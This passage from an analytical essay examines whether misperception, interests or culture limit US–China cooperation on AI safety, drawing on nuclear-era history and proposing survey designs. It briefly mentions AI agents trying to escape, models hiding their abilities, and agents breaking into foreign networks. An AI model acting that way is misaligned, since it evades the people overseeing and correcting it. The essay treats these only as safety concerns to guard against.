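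The people who use these arguments may believe them. We all check convenient claims less carefully than inconvenient ones, and a politician who is wrong about a foreign country rarely suffers politically for it. Donald Trump's claim that China has no guardrails was easy to disprove, but few American voters know from experience that chatbots have to be registered there.

Foreign governments also hear the arguments politicians make to voters. When American senators say that the country must beat China, Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether American safety proposals serve the same aim. Chinese talk of containment gives Americans reason to expect China to refuse those proposals. APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, from a network of security specialists in the Asia-Pacific region, argues that neither country's officials have enough control over the nationalist forces they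 exploit. A leader who has told the public for years that a rival can't be trusted may find it hard to sign an agreement with it, even after changing his own mind.

The Chinese Communist Party has a further reason to suspect American offers to cooperate. The Strategist's *The 'regime security dilemma' in US–China relations* points out that many Americans supported engagement with China because they hoped to transform it, so the Party often saw engagement itself as a threat. Even if an American university that invites Chinese engineers to study AI safety wants only to prevent accidents, a Party official could worry about what else the engineers might learn there.

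### How a false belief comes to look true

Suppose American officials wrongly believe that China would never accept limits on its most advanced AI. Their belief could produce the evidence for itself in three steps:

1. They see no point in offering limits of their own, so they let American companies race and tighten chip controls to protect their lead.
2. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold China back. They push companies to catch up and treat American safety proposals as traps.
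3. American officials see China racing and rejecting safety proposals, and feel that they were right all along.

The same loop could begin with Chinese officials believing that American safety proposals are only a means of containing China. They would then reject a sincere proposal, and Americans who had argued for cooperation would lose influence to those who preferred chip controls.

Parts of this loop have happened, as in the quarrel in Geneva over chip restrictions. But American officials had other reasons for the restrictions, such as keeping a military advantage, and might have imposed them even if they had thought China was deeply worried about AI. The record is consistent with the loop but doesn't show that a false belief started it.

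The American prediction that China will race comes true in this story. The mistake is to think that China would have raced whatever the United States did. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is determined to race and a 50 per cent chance that it would slow down if the United States did. The United States races, and so does China. Either kind of Chinese government would race in this situation, so the official has learned nothing about which kind she faces and should keep her estimate at 50 per cent.

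But suppose she forgets the effect of American conduct and assumes that a willing China would have raced only 40 per cent of the time. She will raise her estimate of the chance that China is determined to race to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 per cent. If the same thing happens the next year, she will raise it to about 86 per cent. She has become much more confident without any useful evidence, because she mistook a response to American conduct for a sign of China's character.

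Governments can also get into a spiral without misunderstanding each other. NonZero Newsletter notes Jervis's point that, in an arms race, a country may know its neighbour is peaceful today and still arm itself in case the neighbour changes. A belief that starts out false may also become true, because years of preparing for a hostile rival could change what both governments want. The APLN essay expresses doubt that the intentions of China and the United States are still defensive.

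### When is it prudent to assume the worst?

Officials might reply that suspicion is part of their job. If a government wrongly trusts a rival with a dangerous technology, it may not get a second chance. Offensive realism, as Yoder and Haynes (2021) describe it, holds that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but the same firmness may frighten an insecure one into arming itself.

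Caution can be sensible even when the rival is probably honest. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China would cheat on an agreement to share sensitive safety research. The United States would lose 100 points if it accepted and China cheated, and 20 if it refused an honest offer. The expected loss is 30 points from accepting (0.3 × 100) and 14 from refusing (0.7 × 20), so she should refuse.

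The same official should reach a different decision about an incident channel. A misleading report from Beijing might do only 5 points of harm, because American engineers could check it before acting. Missing a genuine warning might do 50. With the same 30 per cent chance of dishonesty, the expected harm is 1.5 points if she uses the channel and 35 if she refuses it. Refusing would make sense only if she were more than 91 per cent sure that China would mislead her.

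These figures are invented, but they show that a cautious decision doesn't require a pessimistic belief. Caution turns into misperception when the official starts to say, and then to think, that China *will* cheat, because that would make her refusal easier to defend. Caution also becomes misperception if she ignores years of accurate incident reports, or takes Chinese racing as proof of bad intentions without asking how China would have responded to American restraint. She should also consider the effect of refusing, since a refusal that pushes China to race does more harm than the loss of one agreement.

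People may be too cautious even when a reassuring signal deserves some trust. Yoder and Haynes's *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* used laboratory experiments to test a standard model of how two well-meaning players can reassure each other. The signals had the kind of effect the model predicted, but players cooperated much less often than it predicted, and their success depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

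## Whether correcting a mistaken belief leads to cooperation

According to P4, correcting the two governments' mistaken beliefs about each other could help them cooperate more. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials who negotiate about AI, but researchers have told thousands of people the truth about a group they distrust and measured what changed.

### Telling people the truth about their opponents

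*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports that Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for political violence by 245 to 442 per cent. Showing participants the real figures reduced their own support for violence by 34 per cent in one experiment and their willingness to use violence by 44 per cent in another. A follow-up survey about a month later still found an effect.

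Correcting similar misperceptions has changed attitudes on other subjects. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a study of Jews and Arabs in which most people in both groups opposed violence, but each group underestimated the other's opposition. Participants who learned the truth became more opposed to violence themselves. In an experiment by Mildenberger and Tingley, whose surveys compared American and Chinese beliefs about climate change, support for climate policies rose after people revised their estimates of what others believed.

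Politicians may respond to correction too, as Druckman, Kang and colleagues report in *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices*. Of the people in these studies, the legislators are the most similar to the officials P4 is about, although their rivals were other Americans.

These effects are fragile. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect on people who also received competing information. In *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), a note about the uncertainty of survey methods or a mention of a rival survey was enough to cancel the effect. Diplomats always have competing information. An American official might read a reassuring paper on Chinese safety rules and get a briefing on distillation the same day.

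*Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* is the most pessimistic study. The researchers reviewed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and judged the evidence that corrections work to be weak. In their own experiments with 2,846 people, they changed what Americans believed about the other party's members, policies and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on hostility or support for violence. False figures that made the other party look worse also changed people's beliefs without making them more hostile. They also found that these beliefs fluctuated so much that the effect of a correction would probably disappear within a month.

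Despite the negative results, corrections sometimes work. Voelkel et al. (2024) tested 25 ways of improving Americans' attitudes to democracy and the other party. In an early analysis, ten reduced support for undemocratic practices or violence, and five of those corrected beliefs about the other party. But participants gave up nothing by choosing a more peaceful answer in a survey, whereas a government that accepts a limit on AI may lose money or an advantage. In the assurance game, an official who raised her estimate of the chance that China would show restraint from 50 to 60 per cent would still race, because she needs to be more than two-thirds sure.

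Sometimes it is more useful to correct people's beliefs about their own side than about the other side. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* recounts a study by You and Lee, which found that American partisans overestimated how much their fellow partisans disliked the other party, and that correcting this reduced support for violence. Similarly, a Treasury official who privately favours talks with China may keep quiet because he wrongly thinks his colleagues would all object, in which case he needs better information about Washington rather than Beijing.

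### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, American officials feared that a Soviet officer might use a nuclear weapon without permission. The United States was starting to fit its own weapons in Europe with locks, called *permissive action links*, that prevent detonation without the right code. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about it.

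American officials knew little about how the Soviet Union guarded its warheads. Soviet leaders kept them under tight central control, so American fears about their security may have been exaggerated. Sharing the idea of warhead locks was still sensible because it had little downside. The Soviet Union later used its own locks, though it is hard to know how much the American information helped.

But US officials refused when China asked for the same technology. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links, and he took the request to Washington. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Energy Department officials turned it down, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty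 didn't allow such help. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The officials gave a legal reason, so a better opinion of Chinese motives might not have changed their answer.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, compares cases of this kind and argues that how much cooperation is needed depends on the technology. One government can explain the idea of a simple lock to another in a conversation, but engineers from both countries have to work together to transfer a complex safety system, because much of what they know is not written down. That work takes time and some trust. When the United States offered to help Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons after 2001, Pakistani officials worried that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

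Some AI safety methods are easier to share than others. A company can publish a list of warning signs that an AI agent is trying to escape, and foreign engineers can use it without meeting anyone from the company. Teaching them a more complex method, such as testing whether a model is hiding its abilities, would probably take longer and might reveal how the model works.

### The nuclear laboratories and the spy scandal

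Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted its exchanges with China, so he has a reason to defend them. When he first visited China in 1994, he was worried about the security of its nuclear materials, because Russia's nuclear complex was in turmoil after the Soviet collapse. He found no such turmoil, but safety and security practices at one Beijing institute were "lax or non-existent".

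The scientists at China's weapons laboratory mainly wanted to work with Americans on basic science, but American agencies were worried about spying and limited the programme largely to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. The programme produced five major workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 scientists from both countries spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

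The programme ended within a year. In 1995 a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China had secret information about American warheads, including the W88 carried by American submarines. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying and that these had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used them to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and noted that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable. Congress and government agencies discouraged contact anyway, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories.

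American suspicion was therefore partly right. China did spy, but Hecker says nobody has proved the charges of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

The best historical support for P4 is an attempt to restart the programme. In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. A Chinese general insisted that Washington first state in writing that the earlier exchanges had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming them, but he could only get other officials to agree that they had been legal. Because of the Cox report, those officials would not accept that the exchanges had been beneficial. China's condition was also a matter of pride. Hu said the report had hurt him and the general personally, and other Chinese weapons scientists found that even their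 relatives seemed to believe they had succeeded by stealing.

Senior people in both countries wanted to cooperate, but a disagreement about the past stopped them. If American officials had accepted the Jeremiah panel's view, the weapons laboratories might have resumed working together.

The United States and China cooperated on other projects without settling the argument. American laboratories worked with Chinese civilian agencies to improve security at 11 facilities with radioactive material near the venues of the 2008 Olympics. The two governments also created a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016.

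Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first thought of nuclear terrorism as a foreign problem, and it took several visits and workshops to persuade them to take it more seriously. They changed their minds about terrorism, not about the United States. Similarly, an engineer who shows how an AI model escaped from a test could achieve more than a diplomat who explains that Americans are sincere.

### Trust in a treaty without inspections

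P4 assumes that the usual mistake is too much suspicion. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how dangerous the opposite mistake can be.

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. American officials relied partly on Soviet honesty and partly on their belief that biological weapons had little military use. But the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products.

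In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

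If Americans had known the truth in 1975, they would rightly have trusted the Soviet Union less. That more accurate belief would have made this kind of cooperation harder to agree on, though it might have led them to demand inspections.

Many Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the United States had a secret programme too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited American sites and found abandoned buildings, and within a year he had moved to the United States. But correcting his belief did not change his government's policy, and he says officials in Moscow still wanted the delegation's report to accuse the Americans.

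### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries would share testing methods but each would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did.

Sheehan wants officials in each country to gain confidence in the other side's understanding of AI and its risks, rather than in its intentions. If a Chinese official says his country takes biological risks very seriously, the Americans shouldn't simply believe him, but they can ask which tests Chinese laboratories use and what the laboratories do when a model fails. Someone who has worked on the problem will have detailed answers. Sheehan thinks that without such conversations, leaders in each country will assume the other is ignoring safety.

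Evidence that the other government understands AI risk could correct a belief that it is indifferent, but such evidence is less useful against cheating. Soviet scientists understood the dangers of anthrax very well, and that knowledge made them better at building weapons. Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and says officials should consider the other government's understanding alongside its interests.

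He also has a rule of thumb for what to share. If a method would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. But nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely in advance. When the technical details are too risky to share, he suggests talking about general approaches to testing.

Sheehan's objection to trading Chinese safety measures for looser chip controls seems right for research, where officials can't tell from outside whether engineers are trying. It is less convincing for simple, observable acts. If China let inspectors into a data centre to count its chips, they could do so even if the Chinese government was unenthusiastic.

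Some scientists and former leaders want much more than parallel safety. In September 2025 they called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. By late November, governments were not close to such an agreement. At a Brookings event on 6 October, the former negotiator James Lewis said that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations would need. Supporters of a treaty can reply that parallel safety does nothing to slow a race. Sheehan himself says that his approach might prove insufficient, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus.

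Sceptics worry that talks mainly help China to learn from the United States or gain time. They can cite New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, which argues that China's nuclear industry grew in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology. Hecker disagrees with the common view that China advanced mainly by theft and imitation, but he thinks its weapons scientists came to America to learn how successful laboratories train people and do research. China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along similar lines. A sceptic could fairly conclude that even well-controlled exchanges can strengthen a rival.

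But China also worked with Russian weapons scientists, and kept doing so after the American exchanges ended. Ending the exchanges did not stop China's progress, and it deprived the United States of one of its few ways to observe the Chinese programme.

Americans learn from talks too. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, says dialogue shows Washington where Chinese AI is going. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she also asks whether Americans want to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to be careful about what to reveal.

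Delay from talks does the most harm if Washington postpones something important while they continue. If American officials keep testing models and enforcing chip rules, they lose little more than time in a slow dialogue.

### What unofficial talks have produced

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a Track II series on AI in 2019 that has produced a shared glossary. Its participants discussed human control of nuclear weapons before Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the idea in 2024. But the Pentagon had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, so we can't tell how much the talks contributed.

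Talks about nuclear weapons have a longer record. Hecker cites Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who reviewed dialogues that included both officials and outside experts. Roberts found that they helped each side understand the other's doctrines and terms, but led to no lasting change in policy and did not much reduce mistrust. Hecker himself briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Biden's on North Korea's nuclear programme, drawing partly on talks with Chinese scientists. He says his assessments had little effect on policy.

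Unofficial talks can at least keep experts in touch when governments stop speaking. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped to organise the meeting, reports that Chinese and American specialists met at the nuclear security centre near Beijing in July 2026, although strategic competition had derailed official work on nuclear security. It is less certain that such meetings make people friendlier for long. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* found only a short-term reduction in hostility between the two groups.

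The largest scientific exchange on AI safety took place in Singapore in April 2025, when more than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for technical research. The resulting paper, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It identifies research that competitors have an interest in sharing, such as ways of evaluating risks and verifying what developers do, and compares this with Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety.

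A second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated list of priorities from contributors in 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The meeting also produced ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving each agent a traceable identity and as few permissions as possible.

The agreement shows that Chinese and American researchers can describe many of the same technical problems, but it was easier to reach because the 2025 meeting left out policy research. Contributors also spoke for themselves rather than their employers. No American federal agency appeared on the list of contributors in either year, though British, Japanese and South Korean government institutes did.

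Some of the ideas may have reached the Chinese government. Two researchers from CAICT, the state-affiliated institute that runs safety assessments, contributed in 2026. Four months later, China's governance framework also recommended a separate identity and minimal permissions for every agent. But security engineers have long given the same advice about ordinary software, so both groups may have borrowed it from them. There is even less sign of an effect on the US government.

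Official backing may therefore matter more than another statement by scientists. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in October that Chinese participants need "that kind of green light from the top", China Daily reported. He suggested that the governments begin by sharing limited information about incidents, including those already public. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, similarly want regular contact to start before an emergency.

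### Beliefs, inspections or neither

Different forms of cooperation depend on different things:

| Form of cooperation | What it mainly needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making one's own AI safer | neither | it protects the country that does it |
| Publishing a simple safety method | neither | it helps even if the rival is hostile |
| Warnings about AI incidents | accurate beliefs | each side must expect a competent person to answer and take the warning seriously |
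| Long technical exchanges | accurate beliefs, and limits on access | engineers need some trust, but visitors may also be spying |
| Limits on the most capable models or on autonomous weapons | verification | a secret breach could bring a large advantage |

P4 is most plausible for warnings and technical exchanges. An American official who wrongly thinks that nobody in Beijing is watching for AI accidents may not bother to report one. A few detailed conversations could change her mind, and she would then be more likely to send the warning because she already has a reason to.

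Correcting mistaken beliefs can also help start negotiations on limits, since a government won't discuss inspections if it is certain that the other will refuse. But accurate beliefs can't replace inspections, because an American who correctly believes that China is sincere today still doesn't know what the Chinese government will want in five years, or whether a Chinese laboratory is hiding something from Beijing too.

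## Evidence that would tell culture, interests and misperception apart

Conversations between engineers can help two governments that underestimate each other, and inspections can help two that have something to gain by cheating. Neither would achieve much soon if people in the two countries had deeply different ideas about what AI is for. The right remedy therefore depends on what stops the United States and China from doing more together on AI safety. There are three main explanations:

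- **Culture:** long-held values lead the two governments to see AI's dangers, or international agreements, differently.
- **Interests:** each government understands the other fairly well but expects to lose more than it would gain from joint limits.
- **Misperception:** each government would accept more cooperation than there is now, but wrongly expects the other to refuse or cheat.

Culture here means a real difference in values. Under P3, officials exaggerate such differences, so evidence for P3 would count as evidence of misperception.

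More than one of these explanations can be true. In the racing model, suppose officials will show restraint only if they are more than 80 per cent sure that the other side will too. If they believe the chance is 50 per cent and someone corrects this to the true figure of 75, they will still race. They will also race if an inspection scheme reduces the reward for racing, so that they need to be only 67 per cent sure, but they still believe the chance is 50. They will show restraint only if both their estimate and the reward change. A researcher who tried one remedy and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the problem it addressed was unimportant.

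### What each explanation predicts

| | Culture | Interests | Misperception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | positions change over decades | positions change when technology, power or domestic politics changes | positions last until good evidence gets through, then may change quickly |
| Variation inside each country | people who share a culture mostly agree | people divide according to what their department or company stands to gain | people divide according to what they know about the other country |
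| Response to accurate information about the other government | little | little | more willingness to cooperate |
| Response to changed payoffs | slow and small | quick and large | small, unless the change also corrects the belief |
| Behaviour towards third countries | much the same with every partner, or warmer with culturally similar ones | depends on what the partner can offer or threaten | reluctance mainly towards the country it misjudges |

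Real events rarely fit only one explanation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish. A shared American culture can't explain why they disagree. Their departments' interests might, since Commerce promotes exports, but the two men may also disagree about how soon China could make good chips itself. Bessent leads the AI talks with China despite being more hawkish on chips, so an official's position on chips is a poor guide to his position on safety talks.

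China's behaviour towards the Netherlands is a recent example for the bottom row. On 25 November, six days after Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, the Taiwanese outlet udn reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting had not mentioned military systems. Chinese culture did not change in those six days, and a conflict over chips doesn't explain the difference well either, because American restrictions also keep the Dutch company ASML from selling China its newest chipmaking machines. Other interests could explain it, since the Netherlands is not a military rival and China gives up little by promising to work through the United Nations. But distrust of Washington would produce the same pattern, so the example counts against culture but doesn't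 separate interests from misperception.

A change in who leads in AI would test the interests explanation better. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. If Chan is right, American interest in the dialogue should fall if a Chinese model overtakes the best American one. Losing the lead would change what Washington had to lose, but give US officials little new evidence of how much Beijing cares about safety. If those officials kept the talks going at the same level, the interests explanation would look weaker.

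### An illustrative calculation

How much a finding should change our minds depends on how likely it would be if culture, interests or misperception were the main cause. The figures below are invented for illustration, and we assume that one of these three is the main cause.

| | Culture | Interests | Misperception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a government reverses its stance within a year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
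| **Probability after a reversal** | **0.08** | **0.53** | **0.39** |
| Chance that surveys find large underestimates on both sides | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Probability after the surveys as well** | **0.03** | **0.32** | **0.65** |

Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a reversal gives 0.03, 0.20 and 0.15. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.38, gives the third row, which adds up to 1. The last row repeats these steps, starting from the third row.

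The reversal nearly rules out culture as the explanation, because values that take decades to change seldom produce a new policy in a year. But it doesn't help distinguish interests from misperception. A government might reverse its stance because a new technology has changed what it stands to lose, or because it has learned something about its rival. The calculation assumes that a reversal is equally likely in either case, so interests remain 4/3 as probable as misperception, and both become more probable only because culture has become less so.

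On these figures, the probability that surveys would show both countries greatly underestimating each other's willingness to cooperate is 0.8 if misperception is the main cause and 0.3 if interests are. That result therefore makes misperception a more likely explanation than interests.

Washington reversed its stance on AI talks with China in the spring of 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. He had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue and found little interest. "That's all changed in the past few weeks," he said in May. In the same article, Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center in Washington, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Eight days after the article appeared, the Chinese government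 announced the new dialogue.

That reversal followed the alarm over Mythos, from which officials learned about AI's dangers but little about China's intentions. One could reasonably put the chance of such a reversal at 0.7 if interests are the main cause and 0.3 if misperception is. With those figures, the probability that interests are the main cause rises to 0.70 after the reversal, and the probability that misperception is falls to about 0.23. Adding the survey evidence narrows the gap to 0.52 for interests and 0.44 for misperception.

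The probabilities assigned to the survey result are also open to dispute. Surveys about climate change found that people underestimated even their own compatriots' concern, so large underestimates may be common whatever is driving policy. If we keep the original figures for the reversal but raise the probability of such a survey result to 0.5 under culture and 0.6 under interests, then interests and misperception each end up with a probability of 0.47.

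The list may also be missing some causes. Asia Society suggests the more immediate constraint on the AI dialogue may be bureaucratic capacity, meaning whether each government has agencies able to run it. If so, all three probabilities are too high. The calculation is mainly useful for showing two people where they disagree. If one thinks misperception is the main cause and the other doesn't, they can compare their likelihoods and look for a study that would settle the biggest difference.

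### Asking officials to guess

The most direct test would be a pair of matched surveys. Researchers would ask American and Chinese officials and their advisers for their own views, then ask them to guess their counterparts' views. They might ask, "Should governments have to warn each other within three days when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network?" and then, "What percentage of officials doing your job in the other country would say yes?"

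Suppose the Americans surveyed guess that 30 per cent of Chinese officials are willing to cooperate on AI safety, when 70 per cent say they are. The researchers should also ask the Americans about British officials before attributing this 40-point gap to US-China relations. If the guess for Britain is 35 points too low, most of the gap comes from a general habit of underestimating other people, and only about 5 points are specific to China.

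A follow-up question would test P3. Officials who gave a low guess could choose their main reason from a list that included Chinese values, China's political system, its economic aims and its past conduct. If few chose values, that would be evidence against P3, even if P2 were right.

Survey questions must separate willingness to cooperate from other obstacles. In 2019 GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* on a survey that asked Americans how likely it was that the two countries "can cooperate" on various AI problems. The average answer was 48 per cent for making AI systems share human values and 40 per cent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy. Someone who answered 40 per cent might have thought that China was unwilling, that the United States was unwilling or that the problem was too hard. The researchers planned to survey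 people in China later, but the same question would have had the same weakness there.

The biggest danger in surveying officials is that they may give guarded answers. If the Chinese government's line is that China supports cooperation, 70 per cent of its officials may say they support it when only 35 per cent do. An American guess of 30 per cent would then be almost right, but the researchers would wrongly report it as a misperception. American officials might also follow their president's line.

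A *list experiment* can partly overcome officials' reluctance to admit sensitive views. Half of the officials see four harmless statements about AI and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "We should tell the United States about our AI accidents." If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second half with 2.5, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, and no official has had to say so individually. But the method needs many respondents. With 100 officials in each half, the margin of error could easily exceed 25 percentage points, and only a few dozen people in each country work closely on the AI dialogue.

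Getting access to respondents would be even harder. Foreign researchers would need Chinese partners and probably official permission to question serving officials. They could interview retired officials and participants in Track II talks instead, but people who choose to meet Americans may be unusually friendly. If the Chinese respondents came from Track II talks and the American ones from the Commerce Department, the survey would exaggerate the gap between the two countries.

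Translation can also create a false difference between US and Chinese answers, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Questions about specific events, such as an AI agent breaking into a network, avoid most of this problem.

### The same proposal with a different author

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. An experiment could test this. Researchers would write a one-page proposal for reporting AI accidents and show it to Chinese advisers, telling some that it came from the United States, others China and others Singapore. They would do the same with American advisers, and afterwards tell everyone who had really written it.

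The researchers should also vary the terms. In one version, both countries disclose the same amount, and in the other, the respondent's own country discloses more. The results for American advisers might look like this:

| Share who would accept the proposal (invented figures) | Equal terms | The United States discloses more |
|---|---|---|
| "From Singapore" | 60% | 30% |
| "From China" | 45% | 15% |

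Here the proposal loses 15 points when its author is Chinese and 30 when its terms are worse, so these advisers care more about what they would have to give up than about who wrote it. If culture were the main cause, the largest difference would be between American and Chinese advisers who read the same equal terms attributed to Singapore.

The main problem is that an author's name can be useful information. An American may reasonably think that a vague Chinese promise to report "serious" accidents will mean less in practice than a Singaporean one, because Singapore has less to hide. In that case, the 15-point drop would partly reflect good judgment rather than misperception. The researchers can reduce this problem by specifying in the text who reports what and how anyone would check, but they can't remove it, since the advisers may expect China to break even a precise rule.

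Participants may also recognise the source. Anyone who follows AI governance would notice if researchers attributed a passage from China's governance framework to Washington. An invented proposal reduces this risk, but people have less reason to think hard about a plan that no government has made.

### Testing corrections against payoffs

To separate misperception from interests, a correction experiment needs at least four groups:

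1. One reads accurate facts about the other government's safety work, such as China's registration of chatbots or America's nuclear-risk testing.
2. Another reads about the dangers of the technology, with nothing about the rival.
3. A third group reads both texts.
4. The last reads something unrelated.

If the facts about the rival make people more willing to make a sacrifice, they were probably reluctant because they had misperceived the rival. If only the facts about the technology do, what they think they stand to lose matters more. The third group receives both kinds of information because each may have no effect alone, as in the example with the 80 per cent threshold.

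GovAI's survey included an early experiment similar to this one. Americans read one of three short articles about an AI arms race with China, or none. The first argued for heavy investment to stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and the other with an appeal from Stephen Hawking to use AI for everyone's good. Only the article quoting Musk had much effect. It produced a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

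None of the three articles corrected a belief about China's intentions, so the result doesn't show whether misperception matters. If anything, it suggests that people respond to information about danger. But the article with Hawking made a similar warning and hardly changed anyone's mind, so the wording or the messenger may have mattered as much as the danger. The study also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between support for military investment and support for cooperation, so measuring only one would reveal little about the other.

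Researchers can use a correction as a test only if they know the truth. They can tell people what share of a rival party's voters oppose violence, because a poll can measure it. Nobody has a similar figure for how willing Xi or Trump is to accept limits on AI. The correction would have to stick to facts about what governments have done, and an official could believe all of them and still expect the other government to refuse a joint limit.

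Serving officials are unlikely to volunteer for an experiment, but many attend briefings. If a briefing on Chinese safety rules had room for only half of the congressional staff who applied, the organisers could choose attendees by lottery and ask both groups the same questions a month later. A Chinese ministry could test its own staff in the same way, though it probably wouldn't publish the results. A guarded official may learn the right answers without changing his advice. The organisers could check for this by comparing the two groups' memos, if they were given access.

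### Comparing private and public words

Researchers can also study what officials in both countries say when researchers aren't questioning them, using speeches, press conferences, internal memos and minutes. For each passage about the other government, two coders working separately in the original language would record whether the official believes the rival is indifferent, would refuse or would cheat, and the reason given. A belief that appears in private memos as well as speeches is more likely to be sincere. A memo that gives Chinese values as the reason would support P3, and one that gives the American lead in chips would support the interests explanation.

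Even short texts can be hard to code. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding, which is about military use, and Xinhua's more general one. One coder might count these as the same commitment and another as two different ones, which would change the measured agreement between the governments.

Evasive answers are also hard to code. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position, since the new dialogue and incident channel looked closer to the narrow American approach than to China's broader one. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always been constructive and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, Sputnik reported. A coder could read this as reluctance about the deal with Washington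 or as reassurance to other countries that China hadn't abandoned them.

Internal papers would help most but are the hardest to get. Governments often keep diplomatic records secret for 25 years or more, so minutes of the 2024 Geneva talks might not appear until about 2049, and the Chinese ones might never appear. For now there are recollections, such as those of four attendees who told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned to export controls. The minutes could show how long the delegates spent on each subject, and their instructions could show whether they had been told to change the subject.

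Leaked documents would be a poor substitute, because the leaker chooses which ones to release. Officials are also not always frank in private papers. A department that wants a larger budget has reason to exaggerate a foreign threat when reporting to its own government.

### What use of the 2026 agreements would reveal

The incident channel and the AI dialogue will produce evidence without any researcher's help. Some possible events would tell us more than others:

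| Event | What it would suggest | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A government reports a serious accident before anyone else knows | it is willing to accept embarrassment for a joint gain in safety | whether it reports every such accident |
| It reports an accident that newspapers have already covered | somebody is running the channel | whether it would ever reveal a secret |
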